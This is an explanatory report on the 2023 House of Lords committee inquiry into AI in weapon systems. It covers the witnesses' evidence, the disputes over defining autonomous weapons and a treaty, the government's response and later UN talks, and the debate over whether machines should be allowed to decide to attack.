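# Evidence to the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems, 2023

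## The inquiry, its witnesses and the policy it examined

In 2023 a select committee of the House of Lords, the unelected upper chamber of the British Parliament, spent ten months inquiring into the use of artificial intelligence in weapons. Lord Lisvane, a former Clerk of the House of Commons, chaired the committee. It published its report, *Proceed with Caution*, on 1 December 2023, and the government replied in February 2024. Most of the evidence concerned autonomous weapon systems (AWS), broadly, weapons that select and attack targets with little or no human intervention. Witnesses disagreed about which weapons count as AWS, whether a treaty should regulate them, whether a machine should ever be allowed to decide to attack, and whether the Ministry of Defence was fit to check its own systems.

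### Autonomous weapons and the law of armed conflict

To use an autonomous weapon, a person gives it a target profile, which is the pattern of sensor readings it should treat as a target (the speed and radar echo of an incoming missile, for example), and activates it. The weapon applies force when its sensor readings match the profile. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, explained at the first hearing in the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) that the person who activates the weapon does not choose the particular target and cannot know exactly where or when the strike will come. Selecting a target and attacking it are called the weapon's critical functions, to distinguish them from navigation and other tasks a machine may also do alone. A weapon can perform both critical functions without any AI, and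 which existing weapons count as AWS was in dispute throughout the inquiry.

In the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 25 May 2023, Muffy Calder, a computer scientist at the University of Glasgow, defined two common terms for human supervision of such systems. A human "in the loop" can start or stop the system's actions, while a human "on the loop" oversees the system as a whole without deciding on each event.

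International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to these weapons as it does to any other. Its rule of distinction requires attackers to aim only at military targets. Its rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage the attacker anticipates. Lawyers judge proportionality by what the commander knew at the time. Hinds told the committee that an attack that causes excessive civilian harm may still have been lawful if the commander weighed the matter in good faith and a reasonable commander with the same information would have made the same decision. Because the law covers how the decision is made as well as its result, much of the evidence was about whether a person or a machine makes that judgement.

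Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions also requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The state carries out this review itself, and the treaty does not require it to publish the result. Vincent Boulanin of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, in the committee's *Corrected oral evidence* of 30 March 2023, counted legal review among the safety mechanisms that slow the military adoption of AI. The British campaign group Article 36, which sent a witness to the inquiry, is named after this provision.

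Diplomats have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols restrict particular arms such as blinding lasers and incendiary weapons. Since 2017 they have done so in the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts, which works by consensus, so a single objecting state can hold up a text.

### UK policy in 2023

The Ministry of Defence had set out its position in June 2022, in the *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* and an accompanying policy paper, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The strategy's scale of autonomy, which the committee reproduced in the summary of its findings, UK Parliament's *Aspiration vs reality* (2023), has five levels. At the first, a human operates the system. At the second, the system assists the operator. At the third, it carries out pre-set tasks that the operator has started. At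 the fourth, it performs an action the operator has selected, under supervision and in specified conditions. At the fifth, "highly autonomous" systems make independent decisions within goals that humans have defined.

The ministry did not set a fixed level on this scale for weapons. It required "context-appropriate human involvement" in any AI weapon that identifies, selects and attacks targets, which means that the type and timing of human judgement may vary with the weapon and the setting. Noam Lubell, a professor of law at the University of Essex, broadly shared the government's view that existing IHL contains the basic rules. But he told the committee he could describe 20 contexts and that the phrase might mean something different in each.

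*Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* also laid down five ethical principles for AI in defence:

- **Human-centricity:** the ministry must consider a system's effects on people, good and bad, over its whole life.
- **Responsibility:** humans answer for what a system does, and there must be clearly defined means by which they control it.
- **Understanding:** the people who work with a system must understand it and its outputs to the degree their role demands.
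- **Bias and harm mitigation:** those responsible for a system must act against unexpected or unintended biases and harms, including any that appear as the system learns or moves to a new use.
- **Reliability:** systems must be demonstrably reliable, robust and secure.

The ministry announced its AI Ethics Advisory Panel with the same paper, according to Drone Wars UK's *MoD's AI ethics panel expert tells Lord's Committee*. The panel's members came from academia, industry, civil society and the ministry itself. The principles are general and cover software for scheduling repairs as well as missiles. In *Aspiration vs reality*, the committee complained that the ministry had yet to turn its slogan into practice.

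### How the Lords set up the inquiry

Since 2012 the Lords have usually appointed four temporary committees a session, each to inquire into one subject. Members sent in 20 proposals for 2023, according to the House of Lords Liaison Committee's *New committee activity in 2023* (2022). The Liaison Committee, which allocates resources among the House's committees, looked for subjects that would draw on members' experience, involve more than one government department and fit into a year. It heard the shortlisted proposers in person and chose AI in weapon systems, primary care, secondary education and horticulture.

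Drone Wars UK's *Proceed with caution* (2023) records that the idea for the committee came from Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat. He had chaired an earlier Lords committee on AI in general, whose members noted that the military use of AI merited its own committee. UNA-UK, a United Nations support association, coordinates the British arm of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and wanted a treaty. It welcomed the decision to create the committee and observed that neither House had created one before.

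A committee of this kind can collect written evidence, question witnesses in public and make recommendations, but it cannot change policy. The government customarily replies within two months and can reject any of the recommendations.

The House appointed the committee on 31 January 2023, and the committee issued its call for evidence on 6 March, as Solicitors Journal's *Committee launches inquiry on the use of AI in weapons systems* (2023) reported. Anyone could respond until 10 April, according to Computer Weekly (2023). The committee held thirteen numbered public sessions between 23 March and 7 September. Lord Lisvane wrote in PoliticsHome that it also visited research establishments in Cambridge, Glasgow and Edinburgh, and UK Parliament's *AI in weapon systems* lists the clerks' October notes on these visits. James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, wrote to the committee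 on 16 November, two weeks before the report came out.

### The members

The committee's 13 members came from several parties, and some had no party affiliation. They included Lord Houghton of Richmond, a former Chief of the Defence Staff (the professional head of the armed forces); Lord Browne of Ladyton, Labour's Defence Secretary from 2006 to 2008; and Lord Hamilton of Epsom, a Conservative former defence minister. The Bishop of Coventry was also a member, as was Lord Triesman, who trained as a mathematician and once ran a bank's trading floor.

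Members must declare their interests at the first public session they attend. Houghton said that he chaired or advised defence and security businesses that use AI in their products, and named Draken, SecureCloud+, Thales UK, Tadaweb, Whitespace and Rebellion Defense. Lord Fairfax of Cameron co-owned a private security company. Browne, by contrast, was vice-chair of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a director of two networks that work on arms control, and an ambassador for the HALO Trust, a mine-clearance charity. Clement-Jones chaired the council of Queen Mary University of London, which employed one of that morning's three witnesses, and a son-in-law of Lisvane had done consultancy work for the International Committee of the Red Cross, which employed another.

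Drone Wars UK, which campaigns against armed drones and had submitted evidence, complained that the panel came entirely from the core of the political and military establishment, and that some members seemed to struggle with the technical concepts. The members' establishment background is hard to deny, but its effect on the findings is less clear. The committee still called for an international instrument prohibiting weapons that could not comply with IHL, although the government did not want one, and Drone Wars UK itself thought the members' standing would make the report difficult to sidestep.

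Two members had the opposite complaint. In the Lords debate on the report (Parallel Parliament, 2024), Houghton said the negativity had come from the expert witnesses, some of them "technical doom-mongers", and Hamilton did not understand why the committee had heard so many people from Stop Killer Robots.

### The witnesses

Drone Wars UK puts the number of oral witnesses at 35. The published lists for the thirteen sessions name 33, as follows.

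| Session | Date (2023) | Witnesses | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 March | Noam Lubell (University of Essex); Georgia Hinds (International Committee of the Red Cross); Daragh Murray (Queen Mary University of London) | Lawyers |
| 2 | 30 March | Yasmin Afina (Chatham House); Vincent Boulanin (Stockholm International Peace Research Institute); Charles Ovink (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) | Policy research; UN |
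| 3 | 20 April | Courtney Bowman (Palantir); Keith Dear (Fujitsu); James Black (RAND Europe); Kenneth Payne (King's College London) | Companies; security research |
| 4 | 27 April | Mariarosaria Taddeo (Oxford Internet Institute); Alexander Blanchard (Alan Turing Institute); Verity Coyle (Amnesty International) | Ethicists; NGO |
| 5 | 11 May | Sir Lawrence Freedman (King's College London) | Military scholar |
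| 6 | 25 May | Jurriaan van Diggelen (Netherlands Organisation for Applied Scientific Research); Muffy Calder (University of Glasgow); Gopal Ramchurn (University of Southampton) | Technical |
| 7 | 8 June | Lord Sedwill (former National Security Adviser); Hugh Durrant-Whyte (University of Sydney) | Security; technical |
| 8 | 8 June | Richard Moyes (Article 36); Noel Sharkey (University of Sheffield); Paddy Walker (University of Buckingham) | NGO; technical; military scholar |
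| 9 | 15 June | Stuart Russell (University of California, Berkeley) | Technical |
| 10 | 15 June | James Johnson (University of Aberdeen); Christopher King (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs) | Security scholar; UN |
| 11 | 22 June | General Sir Chris Deverell (former head of Joint Forces Command); Tsvetelina van Benthem (University of Oxford) | Military; lawyer |
| 12 | 29 June | Laura Nolan (Stanza Systems); Taniel Yusef (Centre for the Study of Existential Risk); Christian Enemark (University of Southampton) | Technical; policy research; security scholar |
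| 13 | 7 September | James Cartlidge (minister); Lieutenant General Tom Copinger-Symes (UK Strategic Command); Paul Lincoln (Second Permanent Secretary) | Government, all Ministry of Defence |

Twenty of the 33 witnesses came from universities or research institutes. Hamilton's impression of a procession of campaigners does not fit the list very well. Only Coyle and Moyes appeared for campaigning organisations, though others, including Sharkey, had long argued for a ban. Coyle told the committee that her employer belonged to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (*Corrected oral evidence*, 27 April 2023). More strikingly, nobody on the list spoke for a manufacturer of missiles or guns, and the only serving officer was Copinger-Symes, who came with the minister to the last session (*Corrected oral evidence*, 7 September 2023). Calder was also one of the committee's two specialist advisers, alongside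 Adrian Weller of the Alan Turing Institute.

The committee also received nearly 70 written submissions from the Ministry of Defence, critics such as Drone Wars UK, and companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Palantir's *Submission to the House of Lords AI in Weapons Systems Committee* (2023) drew on the firm's experience providing software for military AI. Its theme was that one has to understand such capabilities in their wider operational and normative contexts.

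The committee's remit was to consider the use of AI in weapon systems, and its questions ranged widely. Before the hearing of 20 April, the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee (2023) announced that members might ask how such weapons would affect the speed of escalation and the number and nature of casualties, and what part private companies played in setting norms. The committee's notice for 15 June covered nuclear "close calls" and autonomous weapons in the hands of non-state actors. Its notice for 22 June covered how a weapon could keep complying with international humanitarian law when the terrain or the local clothing changed, and its notice for 29 June included the question of whether anyone could reliably delegate judgements of necessity or proportionality to a machine.

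### The reply

The UK government counted 36 conclusions and recommendations in the report. It published its response, Command Paper CP 1023, on 21 February 2024, as Technology's Legal Edge's *Building a smarter smartbomb* (2024) noted, about three weeks after the customary two-month deadline. The committee no longer existed by then, because its members' terms had ended on 23 November 2023, the date given in UK Parliament's *Lord Houghton of Richmond*. The full House instead debated the report on 19 April 2024, on a motion only to "take note" of it.

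Lisvane gave the government's reply qualified praise in that debate. He welcomed its willingness to explore a system for licensing and recertifying the operators of AI-enabled weapons, and its recognition that the ministry should keep ultimate ownership of its data when it signs contracts with suppliers. The committee had also asked the government to lead efforts to prohibit AI in nuclear command, control and communications, the systems through which a state detects an attack and orders its response. Members feared that AI would shorten the time for decisions, and that an enemy might hack the software or poison its training data. Ministers agreed that humans must stay in control of these systems but would not commit to removing AI from them entirely. The government did not change its position on an operational definition of AWS or on a new international instrument to regulate them.

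## Defining autonomous weapons and the call for a treaty

Most of the Royal Navy's major ships carry Phalanx, a gun that protects the ship at close range. Lord Hamilton explained in the Lords debate of April 2024 that the crew can use it manually or let it identify approaching targets and open fire by itself (Hansard, 2024). Phalanx is a difficult case for anyone defining autonomous weapons, because including it would cover a weapon that sailors depend on and few witnesses objected to, while excluding it would require explaining why a gun that picks its own targets is not autonomous.

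### Four definitions and what they cover

Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the House of Lords AI in Weapon Systems Committee that an autonomous weapon is "a weapon system that selects and applies force to targets without human intervention", whether or not it uses AI. Hinds accepted that this broad definition includes air defences on warships, protective weapons on tanks and even mines, as very rudimentary autonomous weapons.

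The US Department of Defense has used similar wording since 2012. Its directive covers weapons that, after activation, can "select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". This includes weapons that an operator can override.

James Cartlidge, the minister for defence procurement, read the American wording aloud at the committee's final hearing and called it helpful. But his assurance about British forces concerned "fully autonomous" weapons, a much narrower category. He said Phalanx was not fully autonomous because it operates only when a commanding officer believes the circumstances justify switching it on. A gun that could switch itself on and attack would be fully autonomous, he said, and the UK had no such weapons and did not intend to have any.

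The committee proposed two definitions, which the UK Government reprinted in *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024). A "fully" autonomous system can, once activated, identify, select and engage targets "with lethal force" without further input from an operator. A "partially" autonomous system has some decision-making autonomy in its critical functions, including identification, classification, interception and engagement.

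The table applies these definitions to Phalanx and three other systems. The Kargu-2 is a small attack drone from the Turkish company STM. Verity Coyle of Amnesty International told the committee on 27 April 2023 that operators can turn the drone's autonomous functions on and off. The last row covers software that proposes targets to a person, who then decides. Hinds classed ship defences, mines and target-proposing software; the other entries follow from the wording of the definitions.

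| System | Red Cross | US directive | Cartlidge's "fully autonomous" | The committee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phalanx, switched on | Yes | Yes | No | Fully, if shooting down a missile is "lethal force"; otherwise partially |
| Anti-tank mine | Yes | On the wording alone, yes | No | Fully, if a fuse can "identify" a target |
| Kargu-2, autonomous mode on | Yes | Yes | No | Fully |
| Kargu-2, autonomous mode off | No | Yes, if the capability is enough | No | Fully, if the capability is enough |
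| AI that only recommends targets | No | No | No | Partially, if it is part of a weapon system |

Cartlidge's category is empty in every row, and it is hard to think of a real weapon that would fit it. Lord Fairfax asked him to suppose that a mass of enemy drones attacked the country, and a person released a defensive swarm whose drones then decided for themselves how to fight. He asked whether the order to release them would be enough human involvement. Cartlidge called the case hypothetical but thought it arguably lawful, provided the programmers had set tight parameters for the drones. Fairfax objected that his drones were fully autonomous once released. Paul Lincoln, the ministry's Second Permanent Secretary, answered that the whole life of the system mattered, including its design. On that view, almost any weapon has human involvement, because people designed it and someone activated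 it.

The committee's definition of "fully autonomous" is close to the American definition of "autonomous". If ministers had adopted the committee's definition, they could no longer have said that Britain has no fully autonomous weapons, unless they were ready to argue that Phalanx does not use lethal force. Lord Clement-Jones said in the 2024 debate that the lack of a definition allows the government to give this assurance.

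The two Kargu-2 rows depend on the word "can". A drone with a working autonomous mode *can* attack by itself even while a person is flying it, so the American and committee definitions may cover it at all times. Cartlidge instead read the American definition as depending on how the whole system was configured, regardless of its maximum autonomy.

Nobody at the inquiry knew which row described the drone's actual use. Alexander Blanchard of the Alan Turing Institute said that a United Nations report had identified the Kargu-2 as the first autonomous weapon used, but that it was unclear whether the drone had been in autonomous mode. He said manufacturers tend to market a system as fully autonomous because that helps sales, then change the specification when its use draws publicity. An engineer who worked on the drone told a writer for CEPA, a Washington think tank, that it is not programmed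 to attack targets without human supervision. Even if that is right, the drone could still count as autonomous under the American definition, which includes supervised weapons.

### The case against defining

Noam Lubell of the University of Essex, the first witness to speak, was not convinced that anyone should be defining AWS for these debates at all. He gave four reasons:

- Almost any definition would include old weapons, such as anti-radiation missiles (which home in on an enemy radar) in use since the 1980s.
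- Definitions stress autonomy when the worry is AI. A landmine has "dumb autonomy", while an AI-driven weapon under supervision may raise every problem the committee wanted to discuss.
- Autonomy belongs to particular functions, and a weapon can have some autonomous functions without being autonomous as a whole.
- The technology changes so quickly that new systems would soon fall outside a fixed definition.

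Lubell preferred to clarify how existing law applies to all weapons and at every stage of targeting. Daragh Murray of Queen Mary University of London agreed, and his main fear was that the focus would be too narrow. AI might identify a target from intelligence data and pass it down a chain that ends with an attack by an ordinary fighter jet. No weapon in that chain is autonomous, and neither the Red Cross definition nor the American one covers this case. The committee's definition of "partially autonomous" might, because it lists identification as a critical function.

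Hinds saw no problem in a definition that covers weapons already in service, because she did not propose to ban everything it covers. She would prohibit only weapons too unpredictable for people to control and limit their effects, and weapons designed and used to apply force against persons. The rest, including Phalanx, would face limits on where they operate, for how long and against what. This seems a good answer to Lubell's first reason. Laura Nolan, a software engineer, argued against his second, telling the committee on 29 June that "artificial intelligence" is a poor basis for policy because its meaning keeps changing. Techniques that counted as AI when she was an undergraduate are now routine. Lubell conceded that a treaty on a particular category of weapons would have to define that category.

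Mariarosaria Taddeo of the Oxford Internet Institute thought the gap was harmful. She said states had cynically defined AWS with "almost sci-fi requirements" so that they could design, develop and test such weapons without having to call them autonomous. She named no country, but the older British definition fits her description. Christian Enemark of the University of Southampton quoted it in his written evidence (Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*). It required an autonomous system to be "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction" and of choosing a course of action without human oversight, which only some highly sophisticated future AI could do.

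Enemark called the UK "a bit of an international outlier" and recommended that it move closer to the American and Red Cross definitions, which he thought it was already starting to do. In 2023 the UK had joined the United States and others in submitting draft articles on autonomous weapons to the UN expert group, and the prefatory statement used much the same language as those definitions. Ministers had therefore already endorsed a description of autonomous weapons at the UN when they refused to adopt a definition in the UK.

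The ministry gave more modest reasons than Taddeo's charge suggests. It had told the committee that such terms had "acquired a meaning beyond their literal interpretation" and that an overly narrow definition could quickly become outdated. Lincoln accepted that a definition was not necessarily a bad thing if it was not too constraining, and said that part of the debate was about what people wanted to use it for.

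### Binding rules and a ban on targeting people

Coyle, a campaigner, wanted a legally binding treaty with a duty to keep meaningful human control over the use of force. It would prohibit weapons that people cannot use with such control, and all autonomous weapons that target human beings. Richard Moyes of Article 36, who also co-ordinated Stop Killer Robots, proposed nearly the same terms to the committee on 8 June. Neither wanted to ban all autonomous weapons. Moyes regarded missile defences as effectively controlled, because they monitor one area of sky for radar signatures that match a set profile.

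Moyes was not sure that any weapon in service plainly failed the test of human control. A weapon would fail it if it kept learning new target profiles after activation, or if nobody could limit its operating time and area. He considered the HAROP a borderline case. This loitering munition flies over an area for a long period, looking for targets that match a profile. The larger the area and the longer the time, the less the user can predict what it will hit. Enemark had a similar worry about the Harpy, an Israeli munition that crashes into enemy radars. It has built-in limits of time and place, but apparently nothing that makes it break off if people unexpectedly come near the radar.

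Noel Sharkey of the University of Sheffield objected to delegating the decision to kill. He did not object to defensive systems such as Phalanx, which he put in a separate class of weapons that "sense and react to military objects". He said the German MANTIS, which shoots down mortar shells, could become the kind of weapon he opposed. According to the manufacturer's small print, he said, it can also locate the mortar. If it then fired back by itself, it would not check whether the mortar was in the middle of a village.

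Hamilton questioned these proposals harder than anyone. He asked Coyle whether she would scrap Phalanx. When she replied that the ban should cover weapons that target humans, he pointed out that an aircraft attacking a ship would have a human in it. Coyle said that missile defences were already in use under existing law. Lord Lisvane, who was chairing, took her to mean that she would ban it, and she said, "If it is targeting humans, yes."

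Her answer was uncomfortable, and probably not the best one available. Nolan later framed the question as whether a weapon may use humans as its target profiles. Phalanx is set to respond to an approaching object, which is a lawful target whether or not someone is inside. The gun may kill a pilot, but it is not set to search for people. Hinds's wording, "designed and used to apply force against persons", supports the same distinction. Nolan told Hamilton that the campaign was certainly not asking anyone to give up missile defences, and he said he was happy with that.

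Moyes's second case was South Korea's border with the North, which has sentry guns capable of targeting people autonomously, though he said that nobody used them in that mode. He would prohibit that use. Hamilton asked whether he would still do so if the North Koreans developed an identical system, and Moyes thought he would. He accepted that such guns could be useful to an army, as anti-personnel mines had been, but said that reducing people to points of data and processing them for death was dehumanising. He also saw a risk that the burden would fall on civilians to keep out of the guns' way. He thought it was easier to maintain a limit that armies had so far mostly respected than to withdraw weapons they had come to rely on.

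The reply is consistent, but it does not settle what the South Korean commander should do on the night. Its strength depends on whether a ban would restrain enough states, and the mine ban is an ambiguous precedent because several major military powers never joined it. It is a better precedent for refusing technical fixes. Lord Sarfraz suggested that AI might produce a safer "smart" landmine, and Moyes recalled that the mine ban's negotiators had rejected arguments that added technology could make mines acceptable.

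Cartlidge thought a new treaty was unnecessary. He said international humanitarian law regulates conduct in war whatever the weapon, and that its principles had been around for perhaps 150 years and were widely agreed. Coyle had already countered this argument in April, saying that the people who wrote that law did not have such combinations of sensors and weapons to consider.

### The recommendations and the refusal

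The committee's fourth conclusion was that the lack of an operational definition of autonomous weapons hampered Britain's policy and its part in international talks. Others had adopted flexible definitions not tied to a technology, and the committee saw "no good reason why the UK cannot do the same". In Recommendation 5, it urged Britain to adopt the definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons "without further delay".

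In recommendation 25 the committee called for swift agreement on an effective international instrument on lethal AWS, with Britain as a leader. It said states should agree on what makes a system compliant with IHL, keep human moral agency central, and prohibit systems that do not comply. This was less than the campaigners had asked for, because the recommendation has no separate ban on targeting people and, as Lisvane explained in the debate, the instrument could be a binding treaty or a set of non-binding measures.

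The government refused both requests in February 2024, saying it did "not intend to adopt an official or operative definition of AWS at this time". Its main reason was political. Ministers wrote that there was a strong tendency in the international debate to treat any official definition as the starting point for a new legal instrument prohibiting certain weapons. They did not accuse the committee of intending this, but they called it a threat to British defence interests at the worst possible time, given Russia's war in Ukraine. They also complained that the proposed definitions were based on what a system could do, so a ban might cover a weapon even if its controls prevented it from ever acting autonomously.

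This second complaint has merit, as the Kargu-2 shows, but careful drafting could meet it by defining the weapon by the mode in which forces use it. The political reason is harder to assess. A definition does not entail a ban, and Hinds and Moyes had both described schemes in which most AWS remain lawful. But the people who most wanted a definition usually wanted a treaty too, so the ministry had some reason to connect the two. However, Taniel Yusef of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk had told the committee that treaty negotiations almost never begin with definitions, which emerge from the bargaining. If so, withholding a British definition would do little to stop a treaty.

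In response to recommendation 25, ministers repeated that IHL was enough. They preferred to work through the CCW expert group. Besides the draft articles, they cited a May 2023 statement in which Britain and 51 other states acknowledged that IHL already prohibits some weapons outright. Britain had also joined the consensus on a new mandate for the group to draft the elements of an instrument by 2025, leaving its legal form open.

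### The peers' debate of April 2024

The Earl of Minto, a defence minister, went further when the Lords debated the report. He said that swift agreement on an instrument "would be a gift to our adversaries", because states that disregard the law could use a definition to constrain the weapons and research of states that obey it.

Lisvane, Clement-Jones and Lord Browne all pressed for a definition. Browne compared making policy without one to making a suit for a man whose measurements are secret and whose existence is a rumour. He argued that even a provisional definition would help, because Parliament could then see what the government was thinking. Lord Holmes, a Conservative, agreed. Baroness Anderson, who spoke for Labour, then in opposition but in government from that July, largely agreed too. She appreciated the legal pitfalls of a narrow definition but thought that having none must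 make conversations with allies and industry harder, and she asked whether ministers would consider an agreed framework instead.

Earl Attlee was not troubled by the ministry's reluctance to define autonomous weapons, since a definition might exclude unforeseen developments. He also doubted that a treaty was achievable. In Ukraine both sides jam the radio links to each other's drones, and a country fighting for survival will use a drone that can attack without a link, unless a treaty forbids it. Lord Stevens of Birmingham thought it a category mistake to regulate AI as a distinct type of weapon. He pointed to a non-binding 2023 political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which more than 50 countries had endorsed, though Russia and China had not. Hamilton, who had signed the committee's report, was "absolutely certain" that states would not tighten IHL.

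### What happened at the United Nations

Clement-Jones noted in the debate, however, that Britain had supported the UN's first resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023, which affirmed that international law applies to these weapons and began consultations. The General Assembly can pass such resolutions by majority, but they do not bind states.

Its preferred forum, the CCW, held a review conference in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Travers (2026) reported beforehand, in *Regulating ‘Killer Robots’*, that states were to discuss there what could form the basis of a future instrument. More than 100 states wanted new law, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's reporting. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led a push to negotiate a binding treaty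 within a year.

The conference ended shortly before five on the Saturday morning. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reported that Russia blocked the agenda on the first day and at the end refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report. The parties agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", without settling what it would contain or whether it would be binding. In the title, Løvold also blames the United States, Britain's partner in the draft articles of 2023.

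The outcome is hard to reconcile with Minto's argument that a treaty would benefit Britain's adversaries, because Russia opposed one. Moscow might welcome rules that bound only others, but a treaty negotiated by consensus was never likely to offer that. Browne had warned Cartlidge in September 2023 that Russia was using the consensus rule as a veto and that the talks had stalled. Cartlidge conceded that Russia presented challenges, but said the CCW had been an effective forum and that making international law required building consensus. The CCW's 128 member states will now continue talks until 2028, according to *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026).

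## Whether a machine may decide to attack

Keith Dear thought the armed forces could settle much of the argument without a treaty, by measuring how often soldiers and machines make mistakes at the same task. If a machine made fewer mistakes, he proposed giving it authority to attack. Dear had been an intelligence officer for 18 years and a science adviser to the prime minister before joining the technology company Fujitsu, and he spoke for himself when he appeared before the committee on 20 April 2023.

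### The argument from error rates

Dear had two kinds of mistake in mind. A false positive is treating something as a target when it is not one, and a false negative is failing to recognise a real target. His argument runs as follows:

1. Some level of risk is always acceptable in war.
2. IHL already sets the standards for lethal force, and testers can check whether a machine meets them.
3. Testers can put soldiers through set scenarios in a simulator, count both kinds of error, and run the machine through the same scenarios.
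4. If the machine makes fewer errors of both kinds, especially under pressure, then leaving the task to soldiers will on average cost lives.
5. It would therefore be unethical not to delegate the task to the machine.

He even expected lawsuits in which a bereaved parent might sue the Ministry of Defence for *not* having used a machine that would probably have spared their child. He would judge accountability for a machine's failure as he would for a soldier who goes rogue, by asking whether the person who delegated to it had checked its training and given it proper orders.

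The fourth step requires the machine to miss fewer enemies and hit fewer civilians than a human would. If it misses fewer enemies but hits more civilians, the error rates alone don't show which is better, and someone has to decide how many missed targets to accept for each civilian life spared.

Lord Houghton, the former Chief of the Defence Staff, had put a similar case to Charles Ovink of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs at the committee's hearing of 30 March. He asked why anyone should prohibit a commander from delegating to a fully autonomous weapon if experts could understand it and tests had shown an acceptable risk of breaching IHL. Ovink called this "a very big 'if'", because he could not see what test would resemble a battlefield closely enough to satisfy the committee. He added that a human would have to remain accountable. Houghton replied that the minister who authorised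 the weapon would be accountable, as ministers already authorise lethal force. Ovink agreed that the minister would be legally responsible, but wondered how far anyone could be held to account for behaviour they could not reasonably have foreseen.

By 20 April, Houghton had changed his wording to say that nobody can delegate judgement to a machine, and that a commander only authorises its autonomy. This is closer to the view of Noam Lubell, a law professor at Essex, who had told the committee that such a weapon is a tool that carries out a function and makes no decisions. If Lubell is right, Dear's error rates are useful evidence about a tool, but they do not justify giving it a soldier's job.

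### Objections to the comparison

Georgia Hinds of the International Committee of the Red Cross told the committee that the claim that machines would obey the law better because they feel no rage or fatigue lacked empirical evidence. She said people who made this claim were comparing a soldier's bad decision with a machine's hypothetically good one. When Lord Grocott asked for specific examples of autonomous weapons improving compliance with international humanitarian law, she could not give any. Dear could accept these points, since he was proposing to collect the missing evidence.

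Her point about speed is harder for him to answer. Attackers must call off an attack if they see that it would be unlawful, and they cannot do so if the machine acts faster than they can follow. A low average error rate does not restore that chance. James Black of RAND Europe, a research institute, told the committee that when a hypersonic missile is approaching a ship, the alternative to an autonomous defence is that the missile hits the ship. Hinds herself accepted such defences. This argument is persuasive at sea, where there are few civilians, but much less so in a town, where a bus may turn into the street after someone has switched the weapon on.

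Lubell argued that a more accurate weapon can lead to civilian deaths that would not otherwise have happened. An army may have to refrain from a strike because it would kill too many civilians nearby. With a more precise weapon, the same strike becomes lawful, even though it still kills a few civilians. To take invented numbers, if a force replaces ten strikes that kill three civilians each with forty that kill one each, it kills fewer civilians per strike but ten more in total. Dear's test would not detect this increase, because a strike that hits the right target does not count as an error, even if it also kills civilians nearby. One could reply that the extra strikes are lawful and may shorten the war, but that is a claim about strategy, which a simulator cannot test.

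Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who gave evidence alongside Dear, doubted that the committee could treat the matter as a question of benchmarking. IHL holds both that everyone has a right to life and that commanders must sometimes weigh numbers of deaths, and people often fudge the conflict between the two. He saw no straightforward way to "capture a British ethics of warfare and upload it to autonomous machines". He also pointed out that machines will do things no soldier does, such as fly in a swarm of 10,000, for which Dear's method has no human baseline.

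Lubell answered the first of these points by dividing the work into separate tasks. Software already estimates the likely harm to civilians, but he could not imagine current machines balancing that harm against military advantage. Using them for the balancing would therefore be unlawful, though perhaps using them for other tasks would not. This narrows Dear's proposal to comparing how well soldiers and machines recognise things.

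Even recognising a lawful target is difficult when the target is a person. Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 told the committee that a person's legal status as a target is based on context, "not based on some intrinsic physically identifiable characteristics". Carrying a gun does not automatically make someone a lawful target. Lubell gave the example of a wounded soldier slumped over a rifle, whom a machine cannot tell from a sniper about to fire. To count false positives, testers must know whether each person was a lawful target, and the sensor data may not contain that information.

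Noel Sharkey, the Sheffield roboticist, described American marines in Afghanistan who had caught a group of insurgents in an alley and were about to shoot. When the marines saw that the insurgents were carrying a coffin, they lowered their guns, took off their helmets and let them pass. Sharkey used the story to show that battlefields are full of events a machine hasn't been trained for. He added that if a machine learned to spare people with coffins, every insurgent would carry one. The story raises another problem for Dear, because his count would record the marines' restraint as a false negative if the insurgents were lawful targets.

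Dear's best reply was that people also fail when they have too little information or too much. He told the committee that the worst ethical incidents in combat often happen because those involved have more data than they can process and miss a crucial fact, which he thought AI could find. But Yasmin Afina of Chatham House had given the committee a counterexample, a US National Security Agency programme that searched phone records for the travel patterns of al-Qaeda couriers and picked out an Al Jazeera journalist.

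### From the test range to the battlefield

A good test result can mislead because targets may be much rarer on a battlefield than on a test range. Suppose that a machine finds 95% of real targets and wrongly flags 1% of everything else. These figures are invented for illustration and do not come from a witness. Of 10,000 objects, half might be targets on a test range, but perhaps only 50 would be on a battlefield.

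| Setting | Targets among 10,000 objects | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test range | 5,000 | 4,750 | 50 | About 1% |
| Battlefield | 50 | About 48 | About 100 | About 68% |

About two alerts in three are wrong on the battlefield because targets are rarer there, even though the machine and its error rates have not changed. If the machine only alerts a person, that person may be able to discard the false alarms, but an autonomous weapon would attack whatever it had mistaken for a target.

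In fairness to Dear, the rarity of targets affects soldiers too. A soldier who found the same share of targets but wrongly flagged 2% of the other objects would raise about 200 false alarms, so the machine would still be more accurate. But a machine can be more accurate than a soldier and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags. Whether to attack at those odds is a separate question from whether a soldier or a machine should decide.

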